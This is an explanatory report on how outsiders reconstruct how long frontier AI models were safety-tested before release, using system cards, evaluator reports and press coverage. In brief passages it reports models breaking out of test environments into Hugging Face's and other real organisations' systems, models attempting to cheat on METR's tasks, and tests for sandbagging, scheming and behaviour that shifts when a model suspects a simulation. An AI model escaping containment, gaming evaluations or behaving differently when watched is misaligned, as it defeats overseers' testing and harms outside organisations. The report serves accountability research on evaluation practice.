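# Reconstructing how long frontier AI models were tested before release, from system cards and evaluators' disclosures

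## What is a testing window, and why does it have to be reconstructed?

A testing window is the period before a frontier AI model's release in which people test it for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, for instance whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. With each release, the company normally publishes a system card (sometimes called a model card), which describes the tests, their results and the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages. But developers rarely publish when testing began and ended, so outsiders usually have to work out the length of a window from partial information.

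Outsiders reconstruct testing windows because time is one of the few signs of testing effort they can compare across models and companies. Time also limits what testers can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, debug them and run them again. Some testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days where they used to get weeks. The Financial Times reported a similar complaint in April 2025.

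### Who tests a model

Companies do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments complement internal testing but don't replace it. Companies also hire red-teamers, people who probe a model by hand to try to make it misbehave. OpenAI used more than 100 of them, from 29 countries, before launching GPT-4o in 2024, according to its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

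An outside evaluator here means any body other than the developer that tests a model. METR, a research organisation funded by donations, measures how long and complex a task a model can complete on its own. It takes no payment for its evaluations but does use the access and free usage that companies provide. Apollo Research tests for deception and scheming, SecureBio for dangerous knowledge of biology, and the security company Irregular for hacking skill. Two government bodies do similar work: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Older documents call both AI Safety Institutes, including OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, an invitation to outside researchers.

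Several evaluators can test the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers biology tests by SecureBio and CAISI, cybersecurity tests by Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI, and Apollo's tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Each evaluator started and finished at its own time, so GPT-5.5 had several testing windows, and any figure for a window has to be tied to a specific evaluator.

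Some evaluators get no testing window. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Without that report, outsiders could not distinguish this case from one in which AISI had a window of unknown length.

Outside scrutiny does not always involve testing, either. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates evaluations that outside teams run themselves from reviews of OpenAI's own methods. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, outside assessors spent several weeks reading OpenAI's results and recommending changes. OpenAI had invited them to do this instead of repeating the experiments. This report does not count those weeks as a testing window.

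### From training run to release

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The developer saves versions along the way, each called a checkpoint, or snapshot. One kind of version, called "helpful-only", has no safeguards and answers any request, which lets testers see what the model could do if its protections failed. The developer eventually chooses a launch candidate, a checkpoint that it describes as the one it will release or as representative of that one. A limited release to selected customers or testers may come before general availability.

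The dated example below shows the usual order of events. The model, Heron, is invented, as are its developer and its single outside evaluator.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January to early March | The developer trains Heron and saves checkpoints |
| Mon 9 February | The developer recruits the evaluator, which signs an agreement |
| Mon 2 March | The developer opens access to checkpoint A |
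| Wed 4 March | The evaluator gets its software working with the model and starts its tests |
| Mon 9 March | The developer adds checkpoint B |
| Fri 13 March | The evaluator finishes testing and sends preliminary results |
| Mon 16 March | The developer fixes checkpoint B as the launch candidate |
| Wed 18 March | The developer closes access |
| Tue 24 March | The developer publishes the system card and begins a limited release |
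| Tue 31 March | General release |

This timeline contains three different spans. The access window runs from the day an outside evaluator could first use the model to the day that access ended or, if that day isn't disclosed, the day the evaluator stopped using it. The active testing period covers only the days when the evaluator was running or analysing tests. The access-to-release span runs from first access to the model's release, whatever the evaluator was doing in between.

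The table below gives the lengths for Heron, counting weekdays as working days. The first two rows include both end dates, and the release rows exclude the release day.

| Span | Dates | Calendar days | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active testing period | 4 to 13 March | 10 | 8 |
| Access window | 2 to 18 March | 17 | 13 |
| Access-to-release span, limited release | 2 to 24 March | 22 | 16 |
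| Access-to-release span, general release | 2 to 31 March | 29 | 21 |

So someone could truthfully say that the same testing lasted eight working days or 21. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate in most cases, so Heron's testing was either long enough or less than half that long. Counting from when the developer recruited the evaluator gives 50 calendar days to general release. The evaluator received checkpoint B, the version released to the public, only on 9 March, which left five days to test it.

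Even the shortest of these figures may overstate the time spent testing. Researchers often share a single access point with other testers, Axios reports, and the developer caps their use of it, so an evaluator can spend part of its active testing period waiting.

The date when a developer began recruiting testers doesn't show how long they had the model. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected public statements about access times with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. For GPT-4, the only date available was August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, about seven months before launch. GPT-5.5 is better documented. The system card, as miclchen quotes it, dates SecureBio's assessment to 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI published the card on 23 April. The active testing period was therefore eight days,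 and the access-to-release span was 21 days if access opened on the day the work started.

Real timelines are also messier than Heron's. An appendix to METR's report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an almost daily timeline. METR got access to an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025, and OpenAI supplied another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the newer checkpoint as final. A day later it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI therefore settled on the launch candidate in the middle of testing, and the results in METR's report date from after the bug warning unless the report clearly refers to the early checkpoint.

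The end of the testing window can also be unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards, with Fable the one for general use. Anyone measuring the time to release therefore has to specify which release of which configuration they mean.

### Why the dates have to be inferred

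An appendix like the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max leaves little to reconstruct, but few models come with one. Many models had outside testing of undisclosed length before release, as miclchen warns, and the ones with published durations may not be typical.

Disclosure varies even between reports by the same evaluator on the same developer's models. Seven months after the Codex-Max report, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The post gives three estimates of the model's abilities, which differ enormously depending on how its attempts to cheat are counted. It also lists what OpenAI provided: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. But it doesn't give the date access began or the date it ended, so readers can't work out the length of the access window from the post alone.

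Part of the explanation is that these documents are mostly meant to establish what a model can do, and dates look like administrative detail. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a fair guide to current priorities, recommends that evaluators state the claim they are testing, the exact system, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the checks on validity and the budget. The budget includes "wall-clock time" alongside turns, tokens and retries, which suggests it means the time a model spends on its tasks. The recommendations do not include the days an evaluator had access, so a report could follow all of them without giving the testing window.

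Confidentiality is another reason testing windows have to be reconstructed. Outside evaluators typically work under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its own. These agreements treat unreleased models as confidential, including "versions and snapshots thereof", along with the terms of the agreement itself, and they require evaluators to submit publications to OpenAI for approval. On a plain reading, an evaluator that tested an early checkpoint still needs permission to write about it after launch, because that checkpoint never became public. If the agreement set the length of access, that would be confidential too. Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years except for trade secrets, which is a long time in this field.

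Evaluators also have their own confidentiality rules. In a post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) places "evaluation timelines" for unreleased models at the most restricted of its six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers directly involved know these timelines, and they refer to each model by an animal codename. METR warns its staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays. It also warns them about confirming that they don't have access to a model, because declining to answer about another model could then suggest that they do have access to that one.

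The agreements make publication a matter of permission, so a missing date is weak evidence of a short test, but they don't show that developers are suppressing dates. METR describes OpenAI's review of its reports as a check for confidential material and says that the review changed no conclusions, but adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. The Codex-Max timeline kept its dates through that review. Evaluators also face a softer pressure because companies grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side", which hardly encourages them to publish unflattering numbers.

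Outsiders sometimes ask developers about testing directly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, sent developers a questionnaire asking whether outside organisations had tested their models before release, and which ones. OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. But companies could also answer that they preferred not to identify their testers, and a company that withholds a tester's name is unlikely to publish when the testing took place.

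In-house testing is the hardest part to put dates on. In the introduction to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI mentions a full suite of safety evaluations and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but gives no dates for either. Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots during training and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Part of the difficulty is that this kind of testing has no clear first day, because it starts while the model is still changing. It may have no clear last day either, because the company can keep testing after launch. An outside evaluator's work has a clear start and end because someone has to switch its access on and off. Nearly every testing window reconstructed so far is therefore an outside evaluator's, even though the developer's own staff do most of the testing.

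## Which documents give the dates, and what happens when they disagree?

Analysts collect the dates of an outside evaluator's work from system cards, the evaluator's own reports, release announcements, model version names, news stories and other people's compilations. These documents were usually written for some other purpose, so each kind establishes some dates well and others not at all, and two documents about the same tests can give different figures.

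### What each kind of document can date

The system card is usually the place to start, because the developer knows when it opened and closed an evaluator's access, but developers vary in how much of this they disclose. OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini names five outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the US and UK institutes. It gives a length only for METR's work (15 days) and no start or end dates for any of the five.

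A system card can also cover testing that took place after launch. In the GPT-4o card, as miclchen quotes it, OpenAI says its red-teamers had access from early March to late June 2024. It launched the model on 13 May, so only about ten of those sixteen weeks came before release.

Developers also revise cards after publishing them. In a changelog at the front of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic lists one correction, to an author's name in a footnote, on 10 October 2025, so readers can be fairly sure that the rest is as first published. OpenAI's web edition of the o3 card is stamped "Published March 1, 2024", but the PDF has 16 April 2025 on its cover. The stamp can't be right, because the text describes a METR paper from March 2025. OpenAI also added a labelled section to the web edition on 24 April 2026. That section opens with an assessment of a different model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, so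 OpenAI probably copied it from another card. The sentence about METR's 15 days is the same in both editions, but an analyst should still note which edition a figure comes from.

Evaluators are the best source for the dates of their own work. In its report on o1-preview and o1-mini, which miclchen also quotes, METR states that it got access to o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and to o1-preview on 3 September, and ended its evaluation of both on 9 September. Other reports are vaguer. For example, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), in their joint report on o1, identify the model they tested only as "a version of" o1.

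An evaluator's report can also appear well after release, which makes it hard to tell when the testing took place. METR wrote that it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, and miclchen includes that week among pre-release access times. Anthropic released the model in February 2025, but METR's newsletter archive lists the results under 4 April, so the week could have fallen before or after the release.

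Release announcements give the end date of the access-to-release span, provided they include the day. Some of Anthropic's own summaries give only the month. The cover of the Sonnet 4.5 card has "September 2025", and Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of model summaries, lists the release date of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "September 2026" (Anthropic, 2026). The missing day matters when windows are this short. UK AISI got access to Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, so from the month alone, the span could be anything from zero to eight days. Anthropic launched the model on 29 September, so the span was seven days.

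Announcements often mention early users too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* includes praise for how the model improved a design product "in early testing". That kind of testing is about whether a product works, not whether the model has dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't mark the start of a testing window.

Many developers also put a date in the name that programmers use to call a model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the name ends in 20250929, the day it launched. For Claude Opus 4.5, it ends in 20251101, but Anthropic launched the model 23 days later, on 24 November 2025. The date presumably marks the day Anthropic froze that snapshot. UK AISI began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November, according to the card as miclchen quotes it. Anyone who mistook the date in the name for the release date would conclude that AISI started 12 days after release, when it started 11 days before. A date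 in a model's name can help confirm a date from another source, but shouldn't be used as the only source.

Press reports are sometimes the only evidence, as with UK AISI's exclusion from testing Claude Mythos 5.1. Unnamed testers mostly give journalists rough durations, though. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test models, but gave no start or end dates.

Wording also changes as outlets copy each other. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a digest of a TechCrunch story, reproduces METR's remark that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time". The phrase "relatively little time" in the title is TechCrunch's, but TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* puts it in quotation marks as METR's own words. The difference in wording is small, but a reader who saw only TechTwisted's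 version would attribute a headline writer's phrase to METR.

### What a non-disclosure agreement means for dates

An evaluator may know its testing dates but not be free to publish them. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. In the post's opening note, METR says it could freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that is now public, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

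A model's release date is public, but the date a developer gave an evaluator access before release is not, unless someone publishes it. Under the terms METR describes, the evaluator needs the developer's approval to publish an access date, while the developer can include it in its system card at any time. An access date in a report the developer reviewed is therefore fairly strong evidence, because the evaluator recorded it and the developer had a chance to object.

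A missing date is harder to interpret. METR says that OpenAI's review led to no changes in its "conclusions, takeaways or tone", nor to any others that it considered problematic. Deleting an access date would alter none of those three, and METR might reasonably have had no problem with it. The statement is therefore equally consistent with OpenAI removing the dates and with METR never including them. METR probably never included them, since evaluators generally pay little attention to dates, but the post doesn't confirm this. The entry for GPT-5.6 Sol should be "not disclosed", with no inference about how long testing lasted.

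### METR's work on o3: 15 days or three weeks

OpenAI writes in the o3 system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days". miclchen quotes METR's own report as putting the work at "only three weeks", which is 40% longer. Neither organisation gives a start or end date.

METR posted its o3 results on 16 April 2025, the date on OpenAI's card, so it had finished the work behind them by then. The table gives the latest day METR could have started if it finished on 15 April.

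| Reading | Calendar days | Working days | Latest possible start |
|---|---|---|---|
| "15 days" means calendar days | 15 | 11 | Tue 1 April |
| "15 days" means working days | 21 | 15 | Wed 26 March |
| "Three weeks" | 21 | 15 | Wed 26 March |

The simplest explanation for the o3 discrepancy is that OpenAI counted working days, since 15 working days are exactly three weeks, but its GPT-4.5 card from two months earlier is evidence against this. That card says METR had access for 7 days, and METR's archive puts the start of that access "a week prior to model release". Seven working days would span at least nine calendar days, so OpenAI was probably counting calendar days then and may have done the same for o3.

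The two organisations may also have measured different periods. OpenAI may have counted from the day it opened access to the day METR sent its findings, while METR may have included time spent preparing tasks beforehand or analysing results afterwards. Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR said that evaluation took two weeks, but its timeline has only 11 days from first access to the preliminary report, counting the first and last days.

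OpenAI may also have given METR o3 and o4-mini at different times. It did so with o1-mini and o1-preview, which reached METR six days apart. The 15 days would then cover one model, and the three weeks would cover both. This explanation is weaker because OpenAI applies its 15 days to the work on both models together.

METR could have rounded up, but the word "only" makes that unlikely, since an evaluator stressing how little time it had would have no reason to overstate it. One of the two figures could also be a mistake.

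In the card's passage on METR, OpenAI says METR evaluated earlier checkpoints, but in the introduction to the same section it says outside assessors also received the final launch candidates. If METR received those too, it may have had access for longer than either figure indicates.

The documents put METR's evaluation of o3 at 15 to 21 calendar days, or 11 to 15 working days, but don't establish which figure in that range is correct. The whole range is below the EU code's 20 business days. The disagreement does affect the comparison with GPT-5, which METR evaluated four months later and also described as taking three weeks. METR had more time for GPT-5 than for o3 according to OpenAI's figure for o3, but not according to METR's own.

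### How one date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 became two durations

The o3 figures come from two organisations that were both involved, but the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 all rely on Anthropic's system card. Charnock and colleagues cite that card for two different Sonnet 4.5 figures. They write in a footnote that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate the model, and in the main text that its external evaluators, like those of Claude Sonnet 4, had only one week of access.

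The card doesn't give either duration, "one week" or "less than a week", but it includes UK AISI's own statement that it got access on 22 September. The launch was on 29 September, seven calendar days or five working days later, so "one week" fairly describes the time from access to release. "Less than a week" is a fair inference about the testing itself, because AISI had to send Anthropic a written summary in time for the card. Both phrases are therefore defensible for UK AISI if the writer says which period is meant.

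The card supports neither phrase for Apollo. Anthropic reports that it shared late pre-deployment snapshots with both organisations and that both sent back initial findings "on fairly short notice". It gives no date for Apollo. Charnock and colleagues may have heard the figure from Apollo directly, but they don't cite any such communication.

miclchen's compilation later quotes the footnote to support an entry of under one week, next to the date from Anthropic's card, and credits it to "Stein et al." The quoted sentence appears word for word in the paper by Charnock and colleagues, and none of its five authors is named Stein. The paper's figure comes from the card, so the entry has only one independent source for a short window, though it appears to have two.

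The same entry has a smaller distortion. According to miclchen, Anthropic described "the arrangement" as fairly short notice with very rapid turnaround. Anthropic used "fairly short notice" for how quickly the two evaluators sent their summaries. "Very rapid turnaround" comes from the card's introduction, about sixty pages earlier, where Anthropic thanks all its outside testers for sharing results quickly. Neither phrase is about how long anyone had access.

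### Using a compilation that a model drafted

miclchen's method helps explain these slips. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The post tells readers who need verified information to check the originals. Its text names no author, and the Substack handle alone doesn't confirm a name. It is also undated, but it includes GPT-5.5, so miclchen must have finished it after OpenAI published that model's card on 23 April 2026.

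The compilation includes only models with a specific or approximate testing duration on record, which affects the mix of entries. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no duration, so it would not qualify that model for inclusion. METR, which often publishes a duration, accounts for six of the 13 entries. Google DeepMind has one, for a model from February 2024.

Several of miclchen's entries agree with the original documents. The "15 days" for o3 and the 22 September date for Sonnet 4.5 match the system cards word for word. For GPT-5, miclchen counts four weeks from METR's first access on 10 July 2025 to release on 7 August, which is correct. The 7 days for GPT-4.5 fits METR's account, although METR was describing the time from first access to release and OpenAI was describing the length of access.

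The week listed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not have come before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, miclchen writes that Apollo has indicated its real testing window was shorter than the 12-day gap between the first checkpoint and launch, but gives no source. The entries also mix active testing periods, such as SecureBio's 8 days with GPT-5.5, with access windows, such as METR's 7 days with GPT-4.5. In the entries above, the direct quotations were accurate and the errors were in the surrounding text, so the compilation is useful for finding passages in a system card but doesn't replace reading the card.

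### Ranking sources and recording conflicts

The best source for a date depends on the event, because a document is more reliable about what its author did or saw than about anything else.

| Rank | Evidence | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dated statement by the organisation that acted: the developer for access and release, the evaluator for the days it worked | Fixes the date |
| 2 | A duration from that same organisation, without dates | Gives a length but not its place in the calendar |
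| 3 | One organisation's account of the other's actions | Checks the evidence above, or stands in for it with a note |
| 4 | A named person in a press report | Fills a gap until a document appears |
| 5 | Unnamed testers, or a date in a version name | Supports or casts doubt on other evidence |
| 6 | Research papers and compilations that cite any of these | Leads to the original |

When a developer's card includes an evaluator's own words, as the Sonnet 4.5 card does with UK AISI's, those words count as the evaluator's evidence. A paper and the card it cites count as one source, because the paper adds no evidence of its own.

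When sources conflict, the analyst should first check whether they describe the same evaluator, the same checkpoint and the same span. This resolves many conflicts. If the conflict remains, the analyst should list the higher-ranked figure first and keep the other unless there is positive evidence that it is wrong. The analyst shouldn't average them, since for o3 that would give eighteen days, a figure neither OpenAI nor METR reported. The record should include each figure's exact wording and the edition it came from, give the range, and mark missing dates as missing.

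Under this rule, METR's figure of three weeks ranks above OpenAI's 15 days as a measure of METR's own work, but the gap may be because the two counted differently, so the entry keeps both figures. The entry for o3 would read: "METR, o3 and o4-mini, early checkpoints. Three weeks (METR's report, quoted by miclchen) or 15 days (OpenAI's card, PDF of 16 April 2025). Start and end not disclosed; finished by 16 April 2025. Range 15 to 21 calendar days." The entry for Sonnet 4.5 would read: "UK AISI: access from 22 September 2025, end not disclosed, release 29 September. Apollo: not disclosed."

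## How are the start and the end of testing dated?

The o3 entry has a length of 15 to 21 days but no start or end date, so it doesn't show when METR did its work in the weeks before release. To date a testing window, an analyst needs a dated event at each end, or one dated event and a length. Developers and evaluators mention many events that could mark the start or end, from the day the developer began looking for testers to the day the testers sent in their results. These events can be days or months apart, so the choice of event often changes the calculated length of testing more than any error in the dates does.

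### Finding the start

A recruitment date is the weakest evidence for when testing started. The only one for GPT-4 is August 2022, when OpenAI "began" recruiting outside experts, according to the system card as quoted by miclchen. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, between 182 and 242 days later depending on the exact dates. That gap is only an upper limit on how long a recruited expert could have had the model before release. Some experts presumably joined later, and one who joined in January could have had it for three months at most. OpenAI didn't state when the first expert got access or how long any of them kept it, so the entry for GPT-4 should read "access length not disclosed, at most 242 days".

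OpenAI was more specific about GPT-4o, stating that red-teamers had access from early March 2024. If "early March" means the 1st to the 10th, access began 64 to 73 days before the launch on 13 May, slightly less than the two and a half months that miclchen estimates. The bigger problem is that this start date applies to a group of more than 100 people, and OpenAI's sentence would still be accurate if some of them joined as late as the first week of May. The date therefore gives the longest window any red-teamer could have had, but little information about the typical one.

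The date a named evaluator first got access to a named model is much better evidence, provided the analyst keeps related models separate. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview together on 12 September 2024, but METR got access to o1-mini six days before o1-preview. It worked on both until 9 September, so, counting the first and last days, it had 13 days with o1-mini (nine working days) and 7 with o1-preview (five working days). Reporting that METR tested "o1" for 13 days would nearly double the testing window for o1-preview.

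Small differences in counting also matter more in windows this short, because one day is a seventh of METR's time with o1-preview. miclchen leaves out the first day and so gives 12 and 6 days for the same dates. METR's "until" is ambiguous too, since 9 September could be the last day of testing or the day after it ended. Labor Day fell on 2 September that year, so METR, a US organisation, may have had eight business days with o1-mini instead of nine.

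An access date doesn't show when the tests began, because evaluators can need a few days to get their software working with a new model. The best evidence of that is a start date for the tests themselves. UK AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.5 "began on 13th November and lasted 8 days", according to the passage of Anthropic's card that miclchen quotes. The passage gives no end date, but testing would have ended on Thursday 20 November 2025 if the 13th was the first of the eight days, or on Friday 21 November if AISI stopped eight days after the 13th. Anthropic released the model on Monday 24 November.

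The release date also makes it almost certain that "8 days" means calendar days. Eight working days from 13 November would have ended on the 24th, the day of the launch, which is too late for a card that came out with the model. The same check isn't possible for o3 without a start date.

The card's statement is about testing, so AISI may have had access before 13 November. Its access window was at least as long as the eight days of active testing. For Opus 4.5, US CAISI had "a one-week window, which included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", so red-teaming might have filled less than half of the window. CAISI may have spent the other days on automated tests or setup. Its week has no dates, but if CAISI finished before release, the week began on 17 November at the latest.

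The strongest evidence is an evaluator's own statement of when its access began and ended. SecureBio reports that it had access to two GPT-5.5 checkpoints from 2 April through 9 April 2026, so the last day is included. OpenAI's card gives the same dates for SecureBio's assessment. Access therefore began on the day the work started, and the count of 21 days from access to release no longer depends on an assumption.

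### Four events that can count as the end

The end of testing can mean any of four dates. The day the evaluator stopped its tests shows how much time it actually spent. The day it delivered preliminary results shows how long the developer had to act on them before release. The day the developer closed the evaluator's access shows how much time the evaluator could have used, and the day the developer released the model shows how long the whole process took.

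For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the choice of end date changes the length by more than a third. Testing lasted 11 days if it ran from METR's first access on 4 November 2025 to its preliminary findings, and 15 if it ended with the release on 19 November. METR gave the length as "two weeks". Fourteen days from 4 November would end on 17 November, three days after the preliminary findings and two days before the release. METR may have rounded 11 days up, but it called the findings preliminary, which suggests that it kept analysing results after it sent them. None of these dates shows when OpenAI closed METR's access.

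Red-teamers' access to GPT-4o ended in late June 2024, after the model's release. If "late June" means the 21st to the 30th, they kept access for 39 to 48 days after the release. When an access window runs past the release date, an analyst measuring pre-release testing should count only the days before release and record the rest separately.

Often there is no end date. For example, miclchen couldn't tell whether METR's access to GPT-5 lasted until release day. In such cases, the release date is the latest possible end of pre-release testing. Any result in a card published with the model must also come from before that day, even if the developer doesn't date the test.

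The table gives the lengths for the four cases with enough dates to calculate them, counted the same way as Heron's and not adjusted for holidays.

| Model and evaluator | Start | End of work | Release | Length of work | Start to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, METR | 28 August 2024 (access) | 9 September | 12 September | 13 days (9 working) | 15 days (11 working) |
| o1-preview, METR | 3 September 2024 (access) | 9 September | 12 September | 7 days (5 working) | 9 days (7 working) |
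| Claude Opus 4.5, UK AISI | 13 November 2025 (tests) | 20 November (calculated) | 24 November | 8 days (6 working) | 11 days (7 working) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | 4 November 2025 (access) | 14 November (preliminary findings) | 19 November | 11 days (9 working) | 15 days (11 working) |

These dates also show how little time remained between the end of the evaluators' work and the release. OpenAI had two full working days after METR's preliminary findings on Codex-Max, and two after METR finished testing o1-mini and o1-preview. Anthropic had one full working day after AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5, or none if AISI stopped on 21 November. The developers may have heard about problems earlier, because an evaluator can pass on a worrying result informally before it finishes.

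### Which release date to use

The table assumes that each model has one release date, but developers increasingly release models in stages. OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It said that the US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it would continue testing during the preview. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives 9 July at 10am Pacific time for the general release. That was already 10 July in East Asia, so a news story from Tokyo or Beijing could correctly give the later date.

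The two releases are 13 calendar days, or nine working days, apart, so every access-to-release span for Sol changes by that amount depending on which release is used. Nine working days is nearly half of the 20 in the EU code, and as long as METR's evaluation of Codex-Max took from first access to preliminary findings.

An evaluator can also test a model between its limited and general releases, as SecureBio seems to have done with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested the model's biology capabilities before the limited release, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous biological requests switched off. After the limited release, it tested the safeguards with BioTIER, a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts. SecureBio doesn't date the safeguard test more precisely. It describes Sol as released to a limited set of organisations and doesn't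 mention a general release, so it probably ran the test in the 13 days between the limited release and the general release on 9 July.

The title of SecureBio's report has the same ambiguity. All the work in the report counts as pre-release testing if the release was on 9 July, but the safeguard test doesn't if it was on 26 June. The capability tests came before both dates, but their start date is unknown because SecureBio doesn't date its "assessment period". The record can show only that they ended by 25 June.

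Which date to use depends partly on what the test was for. A capability test shows what a user could do with the model, and the first outside customers could use Sol on 26 June. A safeguard test mainly examines what happens when anyone can try to misuse the model, so the general release on 9 July is arguably the relevant date. There is a reasonable case for using the general release throughout, because the preview partners were few and OpenAI had shared their names with the government, so they posed much less risk than the public would.

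But using the general release date by default can overstate how long testing lasted. An evaluator that stopped work on 25 June would appear to have tested for 13 more days because of the preview, and a developer could lengthen every access-to-release span by holding a longer preview. It is better to measure to the limited release unless there is evidence that the evaluator kept testing during the preview, in which case the record should give both figures. For SecureBio and Sol, this means using 26 June for the capability tests and 9 July for the safeguard test. OpenAI's statement that it would continue testing during the preview isn't enough to use 9 July for every evaluator, because it doesn't identify who did the testing.

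OpenAI also wrote that it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in Sol's protections and fixing them. It gave no start or end date for this work, though most of it presumably came before 26 June. The statement shows that in-house testing of the safeguards took more than a week, but not how long OpenAI tested the model overall.

### What the GPT-6 Astra card dates

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), one of the newest system cards, includes results from five named outside organisations: Gray Swan, UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. It gives no calendar dates for their testing, and it gives a duration only for Apollo, which tested the model for three days. For two of those days Apollo had "high-throughput access", which presumably means that it could send the model many requests at once.

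An analyst can still work out the latest possible dates for those three days. OpenAI publishes a dated change log with the card, and the log lists no new results from outside evaluators, so Apollo must have started by 31 August and finished by 2 September. There is no firm earliest date. OpenAI describes the version that Apollo tested as near-final, which suggests that the test took place close to release, but doesn't date that version either.

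The same reasoning shows that SecureBio tested Astra's safeguards before release, since the card includes its BioTIER result. SecureBio ran that test on Sol only after the limited release. For Astra, OpenAI reports UK AISI's findings and adds that AISI "is currently performing follow-up experiments" to find out whether the model's behaviour depended on its suspicion that the test was a simulation. AISI was therefore still testing when OpenAI published the card, so the release itself marks the end of its pre-release testing.

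Developers rarely date their own tests, but the contents of a test sometimes show the earliest date the developer could have run it. One of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests for Astra uses only software vulnerabilities that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends. OpenAI labels this set "June–August 2026". If the label is accurate, OpenAI ran the complete test between 1 August and 2 September, a period of 33 days. These dates cover only one test and don't show when OpenAI began testing Astra.

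Other details in the card show the order of tests but not their dates. OpenAI built two of its alignment tests after it had finished training Astra, one on whether the model accepts a refusal from an automated reviewer and one on whether it respects warnings. It developed another after an incident it disclosed on 21 July, in which several of its models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That test therefore dates from roughly the last two months before release.

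UK AISI's new test for Astra can be dated in a similar way, with less confidence. AISI based it on "recently observed cases" of models attacking software supply chains, such as by planting malicious code in a package that other people install. Anthropic disclosed such a case on 30 July, five weeks before Astra's release. If AISI based its test on cases that were already public, it probably tested Astra in August. But AISI works closely with developers and may have known about such cases earlier, so August is only the most likely month.

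The running time of a test gives a minimum length for the testing period. OpenAI's experts set Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The model succeeded after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the official release's protections. It then took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. The test therefore lasted at least 41 hours, not counting the time the experts spent checking the first result.

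The change log also shows that some results in the current edition date from after the release. On 22 September, OpenAI added new scores for Astra on updated versions of several alignment tests, and corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier run. An analyst who treated every result in the card as pre-release would include tests from up to 19 days after the launch. The same update added an appendix on two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released that day. The top of the page is still dated 3 September, and using that date for GPT-6 Sol's release would put it 19 days too early.

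### What an interruption does to a window

All of these calculations assume that testing continued without a break, but Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a review of test transcripts, begun that day, had found signs that Claude models had reached the internet during tests that should have been sealed off. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

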